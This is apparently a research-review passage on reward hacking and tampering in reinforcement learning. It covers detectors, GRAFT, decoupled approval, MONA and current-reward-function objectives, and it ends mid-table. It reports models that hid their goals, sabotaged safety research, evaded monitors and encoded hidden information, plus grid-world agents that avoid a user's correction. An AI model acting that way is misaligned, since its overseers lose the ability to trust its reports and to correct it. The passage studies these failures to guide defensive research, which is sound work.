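Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment From Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) used more realistic training. The researchers continued training a pretrained model on ordinary text mixed with 1% invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as exiting a program with a success code before the tests run. They then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7. These environments were vulnerable to the tricks, but the researchers hadn't modified them to make cheating easier.

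As the model learned to cheat more often, its scores on tests of other misbehaviour rose too. It hid its actual objectives when asked about them, cooperated with simulated hackers, disrupted monitoring, and tried to shift blame onto other AI agents. When the researchers let it work on the code for their own project, it tried to sabotage research on preventing reward hacking. In comparison runs where they prevented the cheating, the misbehaviour scores stayed at zero, which suggests that learning to cheat contributed to the other misbehaviour.

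Sabotaging that research could help a model earn reward by cheating later. Helping hackers or blaming a colleague has no such obvious benefit. The model may have learned something broader than a desire for reward, such as a general willingness to break rules. So even if Turner is right that training seldom produces agents that aim at reward, rewarding cheating can produce an agent that causes harm for other reasons.

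After safety training based on human feedback, the model gave acceptable answers in ordinary chat but continued to misbehave when it acted as an agent. The simplest explanation is that the safety training consisted of chats and didn't carry over to other kinds of work. Consistent with this, a more varied mix of training scenarios helped. Reward-seeking could make the problem worse. Højmark and colleagues warn that training a reward-seeker against bad behaviour may only teach it which behaviour graders reward in that setting. They report that in earlier work, training against covert misbehaviour carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

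The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly didn't follow. The tests and their loopholes were unchanged, so a successful cheat earned the same reward as before. What a model learns from a reward therefore seems to depend partly on how the instructions present the rewarded action. This fits Turner's view of reward better than the idea that every rewarded cheat teaches a model to want reward.

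The 2025 study was still partly artificial. The model learned the tricks from invented documents, and the researchers used environments where those tricks would work. Many tests of wider misbehaviour also used staged situations, such as the simulated hackers. But the coding environments were real, and current models find ways to cheat without such documents.

Inoculation prompting is also only a partial remedy. Højmark and colleagues note that it can still lead to unwanted behaviour in new settings. The model also still cheats on its programming tasks, so developers who want working code still have to close the loopholes or stop rewarding their use.

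## Can tampering be detected and penalised?

Developers can often detect tampering, but penalising it works reliably only if the detector catches every kind of tampering the agent can find. Otherwise, training rewards the kinds it misses.

To penalise tampering, a developer collects examples of tampering and of honest work, trains a detector to tell them apart, and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever it detects tampering. The rest of the training process stays the same.

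Take the earlier example, in which working earns 1 and tampering earns 10. Suppose the penalty is 20 and the detector catches 99% of tampering. If it misses the other 1% at random, every act of tampering earns 10 − 0.99 × 20 = −9.8 on average, so the agent does better by working. Even a detector that caught only half would be enough, since tampering would then earn 0. But suppose there are two ways to tamper, a common one that the detector always catches and a rare one that it always misses:

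| Action | Reward before penalty | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Common tampering | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Rare tampering | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The detector still catches 99% of tampering if 99% of it is the common kind, but the agent's best action is now the rare kind. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern, in which a penalty rules out an agent's best option but the next best may be a very similar one that doesn't trigger the penalty. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because the rare kind never incurs it, and it makes false alarms more harmful. With a penalty of 20, a detector that wrongly fires on 5% of honest work cancels, on average, all the reward that honest work earns.

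Uesato and colleagues agree that a detector that misses nothing should be sufficient. One of their REALab experiments came close to testing this. They trained a simulated supervisor with a penalty based on the simulator's own comparison of true and observed reward, which catches all tampering. Agents that learned from this supervisor's approval tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, while agents trained with a supervisor that ignored tampering tampered often. These agents maximised only immediate feedback, which may have helped. Outside a simulation, developers don't have the true reward to compare with the observed one.

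### A detector that had missed nothing

Uesato and colleagues also trained a neural network to detect tampering in the REALab task where two movable blocks store the agent's reward. The training data were labelled episodes from the standard agent and from the agent that received the true reward directly. When tested on a standard agent whose episodes weren't in the training data, the network flagged 98% of all episodes and missed none in which tampering occurred.

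The researchers then trained a new agent with a penalty that grew with the detector's estimated probability of tampering. An agent that kept moving the blocks could override the penalty, so they also ended the episode whenever that probability exceeded 0.5.

| Source of reward | Detector used in training | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | No | 78% | 1.0 |
| Blocks | Yes | 84% | 1.2 |
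| Simulator | No | 6% | 14.8 |
| Simulator | Yes | 2% | 14.4 |

The detector didn't help when the reward was stored in the blocks. The agent tampered in 84% of episodes with the detector, compared with 78% for the standard agent, but this rise means little because the standard agent's rate varied by 20% between runs. In 46% of all episodes, the agent tampered and the detector never stopped it. The detector therefore failed in more than half of the episodes with tampering, although it had missed none in its test.

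The new agent took longer to start tampering than the standard agent did. The standard agent moved a single block to where it gave a high reading, whereas the new agent turned back and forth between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time.

When the simulator supplied the true reward, the same detector cut tampering by two thirds. Moving the blocks gained that agent nothing, so training did not reinforce any moves that the detector missed. It probably did miss some, since it ended 0% of this agent's episodes even though some tampering remained. When the reward came from the blocks, however, an undetected move could earn hundreds of times the usual reward, and training reinforced it.

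The detector's perfect test result was accurate for the agent tested, but that agent had never had a reason to avoid the detector. The robots' success classifiers had the same weakness.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found the same effect in a small language model trained against monitors. The paper also compared realistic monitors with simulated ones, made by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well as or better than realistic monitors that were at least as accurate. Random errors leave no pattern for a model to learn, so a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it will work.

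The strength of the penalty also matters. In the coding task, light penalties failed to deter cheating. With the heaviest kind, 40% of runs ended with the model giving correct answers less than half as often as at the start. Better design can help. On a task where a model earned reward by inventing facts for biographies, a basic judge model had no effect, but a more capable judge that triggered at a lower threshold, combined with easier training examples, stopped the invention completely. Easier tasks also reduced cheating without any monitor. Every run ended in cheating on the hardest set of coding problems, compared with 60% on the easiest. This fits the earlier calculation that training reinforces cheating most strongly on tasks a model can't do. Still, Wong and colleagues conclude that none of their methods fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance.

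### Keeping the cheating in a removable part

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces GRAFT, a method that uses a detector without changing the reward. GRAFT adds two small sets of parameters to a trained language model and freezes the original ones. One set is meant to learn the task and the other to learn the cheating. After training, the developer deletes the second set.

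Both sets are active while the model attempts its tasks. A monitor then checks each attempt, and its verdict determines which parameters learn from it:

| Attempt | Change to the kept set | Change to the removable set |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Normal | Normal |
| Flagged as cheating | None | Doubled |
| Practice with the removable set switched off | Normal | None |

A flagged cheat still earns its full reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding the monitor. The doubling makes up for the kept set not learning from that attempt. Without the doubling, flagged cheats would be reinforced less than unflagged ones, so the monitor would act as a mild penalty.

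GRAFT also leaves flagged attempts out of the average score against which it compares each attempt. Suppose a model makes four attempts. Two flagged cheats and an honest success each score 1, and an honest failure scores 0. The ordinary average is 0.75, which puts the honest success only 0.25 above average and the failure 0.75 below. GRAFT averages only the two unflagged attempts, which gives 0.5, so the success is 0.5 above and the failure 0.5 below. The kept set can then learn from honest attempts without the cheats raising the average they are compared with.

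The practice in the last row of the table prepares the model to work without the removable set. Ideally, this practice uses tasks where cheating is impossible.

In their main experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic game. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once, and return both its solution and the program that checks it. It could cheat by returning a check that always passes, by dropping the rule about using each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the checks that always pass.

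| Training | Attempts with any kind of cheating |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | 28% |
| GRAFT without using the monitor | about 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the cheat that the monitor could detect, but the model learned to drop the rule about the numbers instead. A developer who saw only the reward and the monitor's results would have preferred this model to those from the other methods tested, except GRAFT. The GRAFT model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of attempts before its removable set was deleted. Afterwards, it rarely cheated, and when cheating was impossible it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model.

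Undetected cheats change both sets, so it is less clear why the kept set didn't learn them. One possible explanation is that a model already earning reward through detected cheats gains less from finding others. That fits the arithmetic game, where the undetected kinds never became established. The removable set may also learn something general about cheating, leaving less for the kept set to learn. Ward and colleagues say their evidence for this is limited.

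GRAFT fails when what the removable set learns from detected cheats doesn't carry over to undetected ones. In one toy task, a much smaller model could earn extra reward by adding words such as "indeed" and "actually" to its sums, and the monitor recognised only some of these words. GRAFT worked with the original monitor, but when the researchers swapped the words the monitor recognised with those it missed, the model cheated about 60% of the time. Models trained with GRAFT also often learned the intended task less well than models trained with a penalty. A model that cheats on every attempt never practises the task, and GRAFT doesn't discourage the cheating.

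The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, tasks completed in a single response, and monitors with simple blind spots. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings where penalties fail, so the results don't show how often GRAFT would do better in practice. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recordings of coding agents, with only a fifth of the cheating labelled. When told to cheat, the trained model never did, while the untrained model cheated on about 30% of tasks. But this was a single run of imitation learning, and the advantage was unclear when the models weren't told to cheat.

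GRAFT also needs a monitor that recognises some of the cheating. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a related attempt that used no labelled examples and suppressed about 63% of the cheating. GRAFT lets the model cheat during training, so it needs an environment where this can't hurt anyone. That is easy to provide for an arithmetic game, but harder for an agent with access to other computers.

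### Penalise, reject or repair

A developer with an imperfect detector can also use it to decide whether to release a model, or to find and repair faults in the reward channel. A missed case has different consequences for each use:

| Use of the detector | Result of a missed case | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise tampering during training | Training reinforces it | No consistent blind spots |
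| Decide whether to release the model | A tampering model may be released | Some training runs that produce honest models |
| Repair the reward channel | The fault stays open | A fault that engineers can fix |

Uesato and colleagues suggest a simple option, which is to use the tampering detector to decide whether to release an agent. The REALab agent trained against the detector still triggered it in at least 38% of episodes, so a developer who checked would have rejected the agent.

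A release test works better if it has played no part in training. Suppose 20 of 100 training runs produce honest models and 80 produce models that tamper, and the test passes 90% of the honest models and 10% of the tampering ones. Then 18 honest and 8 tampering models pass, so 69% of the models that pass are honest. If the developer instead builds the test into the reward, and every model learns to pass without becoming more honest, only 20% of the models that pass are honest. This second case is deliberately pessimistic, since a penalty may make some models honest, but the developer couldn't use the test to tell which ones.

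Testing at the end also puts some selection pressure on the models. If none of the runs produces an honest model, a developer who retrains until one passes will release a tampering model after about ten runs. This pressure is much weaker than that of a penalty, which can affect every attempt in training, but it grows with the number of models the developer tries.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on monitors' signals if these are strong and varied enough, but should keep some for evaluation only. A monitor kept out of training can still become less reliable. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

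A detector can be less reliable when the aim is to repair faults rather than penalise tampering, because it has to catch each kind of tampering only once. If an agent exploits a fault 500 times and the detector has a 1% chance of catching each case, the chance of missing all 500 is below 1%, provided the misses are independent. Jackson and colleagues used monitoring this way when they changed the reward that had favoured needless questions.

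A repair can also stop tampering that the detector would have missed. In REALab, fastening the blocks to the floor would stop an agent from moving them, whether far at once or a little at a time. In the arithmetic game, Ward and colleagues made cheating impossible on some problems by grading only the model's expression, using their own check and the original numbers. This prevented all three ways of cheating, although the monitor could detect only one.

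The model may keep habits it learned before the repair, so the developer may need to retrain it from an earlier version. Some channels, such as the ratings a user gives a personal assistant, can't be repaired this way.

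## Can an agent learn from feedback it can influence?

An agent can learn from feedback it can influence, as long as its influence adds the same amount to every answer it might get. In decoupled approval, the supervisor evaluates one action while the agent takes another, so an action that disturbs the feedback gets no special credit for doing so. The method can fail when the influence favours particular answers, as flattery might. A newer method, MONA, removes the reward for tricks that take several steps, but not for single-step tricks.

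### Asking from another room

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the house-cleaning robot can learn the reward for standing in the shower only by standing there, where its sensor fails. Everitt and colleagues (2017) proposed decoupled reinforcement learning, which lets an agent learn about the reward in one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could go to the kitchen and ask someone there what they think of it standing in the shower.

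A version of their smallest example has two places, the kitchen and the shower, and rewards of 0 or 1. The robot knows that at most one of the two places corrupts its readings. In the kitchen it reads 0 for the kitchen, and in the shower it reads 1 for the shower. An ordinary learner can't tell whether both readings are right, the shower is really worth 0, or the kitchen is really worth 1. It can rule out only the case where both readings are wrong. Suppose instead that the robot gets readings for both places from each place, and the two sets agree. The readings must then be right, because they could be wrong only if both places were corrupt, and at most one is.

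Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose at most q places corrupt the readings. The agent can learn a state's true reward if it can get a reading of that state from one place known to be safe, such as the laboratory, or from more than 2q places. With two corrupt places, five are enough, because at least three of the five readings are correct and the agent can take the majority value.

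The proof assumes that corruption depends on the agent's location and that most locations cause none. This is reasonable for a wet sensor. But a supervisor who is wrong about showers will be wrong in every room, and voting can't correct that. The personal assistant has a similar problem because all its ratings come from the same user. If that user has drifted into giving high ratings, the assistant has no reliable ratings to compare them with.

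### Hugh and Arthur

Decoupled approval uses a kind of feedback that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* illustrates the proposal with an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

Arthur can still take actions whose benefits come much later, because Hugh considers later consequences when rating an action. But Arthur depends on Hugh's foresight, so in chess he plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. The less capable of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. Christiano suggested raising that limit by giving Hugh hours to think, along with assistants, powerful computers, or even Arthur's help.

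In return, mistakes should do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will work carelessly too, and somebody will probably notice. An agent with a badly specified goal may instead have a reason to hide the problem.

In one version, Arthur learns from examples. Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any moment, even one Arthur didn't take, and Arthur updates its predictions. The essay argues that Arthur won't try to manipulate these ratings, because it only picks the action with the best predicted rating. But the essay also concedes that the prediction depends on what Arthur expects to do, since Arthur's actions affect what Hugh does later. If tampering would lead Hugh to enter a high rating for tampering, an accurate prediction would include that effect, so Arthur could choose to tamper even though it is short-sighted.

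### One action to take and one to ask about

An agent could describe each action to a supervisor and wait for a score before acting. Tampering couldn't affect its own score, because the score would arrive first. But this would be slow, since someone would have to score every action before the agent could take it. Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval to get a similar benefit without the wait.

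The supervisor gives approval feedback, which already accounts for an action's later consequences. The agent therefore optimises myopically, with γ = 0, because adding up future approval would count those consequences twice. The agent chooses the action it asks about, called the query, separately from the action it takes.

The simplest version uses a policy gradient, a method that directly adjusts the probabilities of a policy π. Each step of training goes as follows:

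1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws two actions from π independently. It will take a and ask about k.
3. It takes a, which leads to a new state s′.
4. The supervisor gives k, as an action in s, the score δ(s, k). The channel adds a corruption c(s′), so the agent receives d = δ(s, k) + c(s′).
5. The learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters by α × d × ∇log π(k | s).

Here α is a small step size, and ∇log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. A high score therefore makes the query more likely, whatever the agent did. The two draws will sometimes give the same action, which is fine as long as they are independent.

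The average change in the parameters, leaving out α, is

E[d ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′) ∇log π(k | s)]

The first term on the right is what the agent would learn from uncorrupted approval. In the second term, c(s′) depends on the action taken and ∇log π(k | s) depends on the query. Because the agent drew them independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

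E[c(s′) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

The last factor is always zero. To see this, write out the average over all queries:

Σ π(k | s) ∇log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change to the parameters can raise them all. The corruption term therefore drops out of the average update, leaving the update that uncorrupted approval would give. An ordinary learner asks about the action it took, so k = a. The corruption and the direction of the update then depend on the same action, so the proof can no longer average them separately.

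### Working leads by one

In the earlier example, the supervisor gives working a 1 and tampering a 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. Suppose the agent tampers with probability p. With decoupling, the average score is 1 + 10p for queries about working and 10p for queries about tampering, so working scores 1 higher on average for every p.

At p = 0.5, four combinations are equally likely. The last column gives the change in the log-odds of working, again leaving out the step size:

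| Action taken | Query | Score received | Change in favour of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 1 | +0.5 |
| Tampering | Working | 11 | +5.5 |
| Working | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | −5 |

The average change is +0.25, the same as without corruption. An ordinary learner sees only the first and last rows, each half the time, for an average of −2.25, so it learns to tamper. The corruption cancels only on average, and individual updates are up to 22 times as large as the average update, so the agent may need many more samples to learn the same thing.

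This works even if the supervisor doesn't recognise tampering or know that it is possible. It also works if the supervisor has permanently become more generous, provided they are equally generous to every action.

### Corruption that favours the tamperer

The corruption no longer cancels when an action raises the scores only of queries about that same action. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. For example, an assistant might sometimes persuade its user that persuasion is good for them, and the user might then rate persuasion, but nothing else, more highly.

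In the numerical example, tampering now adds 10 to the feedback only when the query is about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, feedback averages 10p on queries about tampering and 1 on queries about working. The method therefore fails once p exceeds 0.1. Training makes tampering rarer if the agent tampers 5% of the time, because tampering then averages 0.5, but more common if it tampers 20% of the time, because the average rises to 2.

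Decoupling still helps here, because an ordinary learner would drift towards tampering from any starting point. Uesato and colleagues suspect that some guarantee could still hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at every step. But the tipping point depends on the size of the corruption. If tampering added 300 instead of 10, an agent that tampered more than once in 300 steps would be past the tipping point.

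An agent can influence the feedback on an action without taking that action. If a chatbot asks a rater to score a flattering reply, the rater has to read the flattery. The reply then gets its inflated score of 10 whatever the value of p. Decoupling doesn't help here because it protects against actions that change the feedback channel, not against messages that change the judgement of whoever reads them.

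### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Uesato and colleagues combined Q-learning with decoupled queries in the obvious way. The agent usually learned to tamper with its feedback, even though it drew the action and the query independently at every step.

This happens because both draws come from the same policy, which changes during training as it mostly picks whichever action currently has the higher estimate. Suppose the learner favours tampering for half the run, drawing it 95% of the time, and favours working for the other half, drawing tampering 5% of the time. Corruption averages 9.5 while it favours tampering and 0.5 while it favours working. Most queries about tampering occur while the agent is also mostly tampering, so their feedback averages about 9.1 over the whole run. Most queries about working occur when corruption is rare, so their feedback averages about 2.0, even though working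 leads by 1 within each period.

An importance-sampling correction fixes this by dividing each update by the probability of making that query. When the agent is mostly tampering, a rare query about working then moves the estimate for working 19 times as far as a common query about tampering would move its own estimate for the same error. Both estimates now weight the two periods equally, so working averages 6 and tampering averages 5, and working leads by 1 again. Uesato and colleagues prove that the differences between the corrected estimates converge to the differences in true approval.

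Ordinary Q-learning had failed in all 100 runs of the earlier test. In the same test, the corrected Q-learner favoured working on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs, and the uncorrected one did so in 15. The uncorrected learner did better when it started with a low estimate for tampering, because it then rarely tampered. The policy-gradient version, which keeps no running estimates, succeeded in 95 runs. It also succeeded in all 1,000 random environments, where ordinary approval learning succeeded 35% of the time.

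### What each part contributed in REALab

REALab stores feedback in movable blocks, so it can test the method with neural networks. The proof's assumption doesn't hold exactly there. These are the results for the Unlock Door task, with the earlier agents for comparison:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, reward from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
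| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward given directly | 6% | 14.8 |

Among the Q-learners, replacing reward with myopic approval cut tampering by 52 percentage points, and decoupling cut it by another 14. Myopia probably caused most of the first drop. Some of it may have come from the approval agents having better information than the standard agent, since their approval scores came from a network trained on the true reward.

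The comparison between approval and decoupled approval is better controlled, because the two differ only in how the agent chooses its query (and, for Q-learning, in the added correction). With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate at which the agent with no reason to tamper disturbed the blocks. Its effect on return, 13.4 against 13.7, is too small to mean much with two random seeds.

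In videos, the myopic approval agent collected apples until it came across a block, threw the block to get a high score, and went back to collecting apples. It didn't go looking for blocks because it would get approval only at the end of the trip. Myopia therefore removed the reason to seek out chances to tamper, while decoupling meant the agent had no reason to use the ones it came across. Myopia may be enough if an agent won't come across such chances during its task, though that is less likely for an agent that directs other software.

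The REALab experiment in which the supervisor penalised tampering provides no evidence that decoupling helps, because approval agents rarely tampered there even without it.

### Tricks that take several steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a related method at Google DeepMind for tricks that a supervisor can't recognise. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

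immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. No reward from later steps enters the calculation.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking, where one bad action scores well, from multi-step reward hacking, which requires a combination of at least two steps. For example, an agent might write a weak test and later pass it with a bad program. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the weak test for part of the later success, while MONA credits it only if the overseer thinks it is a good test.

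Unlike decoupled approval, MONA scores the action the agent takes, so it does not protect against an action that immediately corrupts its own score, as when the REALab agent threw the block. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think its current action will turn out well. It no longer has an incentive to arrange higher scores for later actions.

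### Tests, loans and a camera

Experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge model scored whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. That score counted a tenth as much as passing the tests.

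One problem was to determine whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. If every test uses such a triangle, the tests are all correct, but a program that always answers "true" passes them. Suppose good tests lead to a program that passes 60% of them, and easy tests lead to one that passes them all. Ordinary training values good tests at 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and easy ones at 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. MONA values both at 0.1, so it gives no incentive to write easy ones.

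The model trained in the ordinary way learned to write easy tests and poor programs. The MONA model had a lower observed reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer, so the size of this advantage may not carry over to normal use.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

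Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. The model had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, the applicant was a Welsh teacher who earned $355 a year more than she spent, and the summary described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary stressed how little disposable income she had. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

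The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world where an agent is meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. The agent gets 1 for each block in the hole and loses 0.01 per step, so it can nearly double its return by blocking the camera with one block and then pushing both into the hole. Agents that looked far enough ahead did this, while the MONA agent pushed in one block as intended. Farquhar and colleagues also started training from a policy that already blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior.

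These results are good evidence that removing credit for later steps prevents this kind of trick. They are weaker evidence that it would do so on long tasks in practice, since the language-model settings had only two steps and the researchers designed all three settings to contain a trick. In a fourth setting, where two agents bid against each other in auctions, ordinary training didn't lead to lasting collusion, so there was none for MONA to prevent.

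### Approval has to come before the outcome

In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried to make approval more accurate by checking outcomes. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker, which no longer learned, and used the resulting decision to score the summary. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because doing so changed the frozen copy's decision. The approval now measured the summary's effect on that decision rather than whether the summary seemed good to an overseer.

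An overseer can also let outcomes back into the feedback by relying on someone else's forecast. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict that the summary would earn a high reward, without explaining why. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final reward and passes it back to each step has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

This restriction can keep the agent from learning good actions that its overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have scored it badly, so MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. But a MONA agent can do more than copy its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval score is the exact value of letting that expert take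 over after the action, because the agent can choose the action from which the expert would do best.

MONA's protection also depends on how much the agent does in one step. If a developer treats a coding agent's whole session as one step, any trick within that session is a single-step trick, and MONA changes nothing. Even with small steps, the programming model could hard-code the answers to its tests in one move. And if an overseer happens to approve of an action that sets up a trick, the agent may take that action and exploit it later. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

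*MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking. It said MONA would probably become useful once they no longer could, or earlier for a developer who couldn't tolerate even rare hidden failures. Models now work on much longer tasks, so the case for MONA is stronger than it was then, although it still reduces performance.

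### What the supervisor has to judge

Both methods depend on accurate approval, which decoupling makes harder to give. A supervisor scoring a real action can see what happens next, but with decoupled approval they may have to score an action the agent never took. For example, if an assistant kept a meeting and asks whether it should have cancelled it, the user has to imagine how the other attendees would have reacted.

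The supervisor should ideally also consider what this particular agent would do next. An ambitious plan may be the best choice for an expert but a bad one for an agent that will bungle the second half, so the right score changes as the agent improves. Uesato and colleagues point out that people may find this an unnatural way to judge, and their own simulated supervisor instead scored actions as though a well-trained agent would continue from there.

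The scale of the scores also matters, so supervisors have to say how much worse one action is than another, as well as which is best. In an example from Christiano's essay, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks there is a 1% chance it will collapse, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected score of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected score falls to about −9, and Arthur doesn't cross.

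Scoring every action would also take a person a long time. The REALab agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, with a score for each. At four seconds per score, one person would need nearly 13 years without a break. Other approval-based methods have learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so far fewer scores could be enough. A reward model could also supply most of the scores, as it does for chatbots. Defining actions at a higher level would help too, since a person can judge where a robot should go more easily than how much current its motors should get.

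But a learned supervisor may be much less useful than the ideal one used in experiments. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated the camera test, where ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of episodes and MONA with ideal approval led to none. It then tried several imperfect kinds of approval, including classifiers trained to predict the ideal approval. The best learned supervisor also led to no hacking, but the agent did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. These were short pilot runs in one small grid world, and more training might close much of the gap. Until it does, the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that seldom gets a block into the hole has little chance to cheat.

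## Can the objective be changed so that tampering does not pay?

In theory, it can. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function gains nothing by rewriting that function. Related changes can remove the incentive to fool its sensors or to choose a convenient person to ask about its goal. Unlike decoupled approval, which changes the feedback the agent learns from, these methods change what it maximises. They all need a fairly good objective to start with, and most of the evidence for them comes from proofs and small simulations.

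### Following the arrows

A causal influence diagram shows which parts of a decision problem can affect which others. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. A small diagram for an agent that might tamper has one square, one diamond and two circles between them, which gives two routes:

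- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward

The agent is meant to earn reward by changing the state of the world, for example by moving diamonds to a goal area, but it can also earn reward by changing the reward function, which is tampering.

Everitt and colleagues use such diagrams in their 2019 paper on reward tampering (revised in 2021). An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. If a designer changes the objective so that no such path runs through the reward function, the agent has no reason to tamper with that function, however capable the agent becomes.

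A causal diagram can rule out an incentive, but it can't prove that one exists. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves that, in a problem with a single decision, an incentive is possible if and only if the diagram contains the relevant route. To draw the arrows correctly, a designer also has to know what causes what, which statistics alone may not reveal. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that assign the same probabilities to every outcome under every policy, yet imply different incentives.

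### Judging the future by today's rule

An ordinary agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, and each one comes from whatever reward function is in force at the time. Current-reward-function optimisation replaces all those future functions with the present one. If Sₜ is the state at time t, Θₜ is the reward function at that time, and the agent is deciding at time k, the two objectives are

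ordinary: the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over all later times t

current-function: the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over all later times t

The agent can still rewrite Θ for later steps, but those versions no longer count towards its objective. It can't affect Θₖ, which was fixed before it acted. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

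*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it enter a command that makes its own scoring function always return 1. An agent that judges each possible future by the scoring function it would have in that future should enter the command, but one that uses its current function should not, because its later self would be satisfied with any move and would win fewer games.

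In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the method in a small puzzle world where the agent can push the words that define the reward. The user wants diamonds, but there are more rocks. An ordinary agent learned to change the rule and collect rocks. It received more reward than the current-function agent but did worse at collecting diamonds.

The current-function agent kept separate value estimates for rocks and diamonds, and maximised whichever one the current rule rewarded. This required query access, the ability to find out how the current rule would score outcomes that hadn't happened.

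### Will the agent accept a correction?

When a user wants to fix a wrong reward function, the result depends on whether the agent plans for changes to its reward function or ignores them. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grid worlds, the user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, but the initial reward function gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The agent can reverse either score by stepping on a tile. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both scores.

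With one diamond and two rocks, the best policies for the three kinds of agent lead to these results per step:

| Agent | What it does | Observed reward | Score under the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Makes diamonds worth +1 too, then collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, plans for changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
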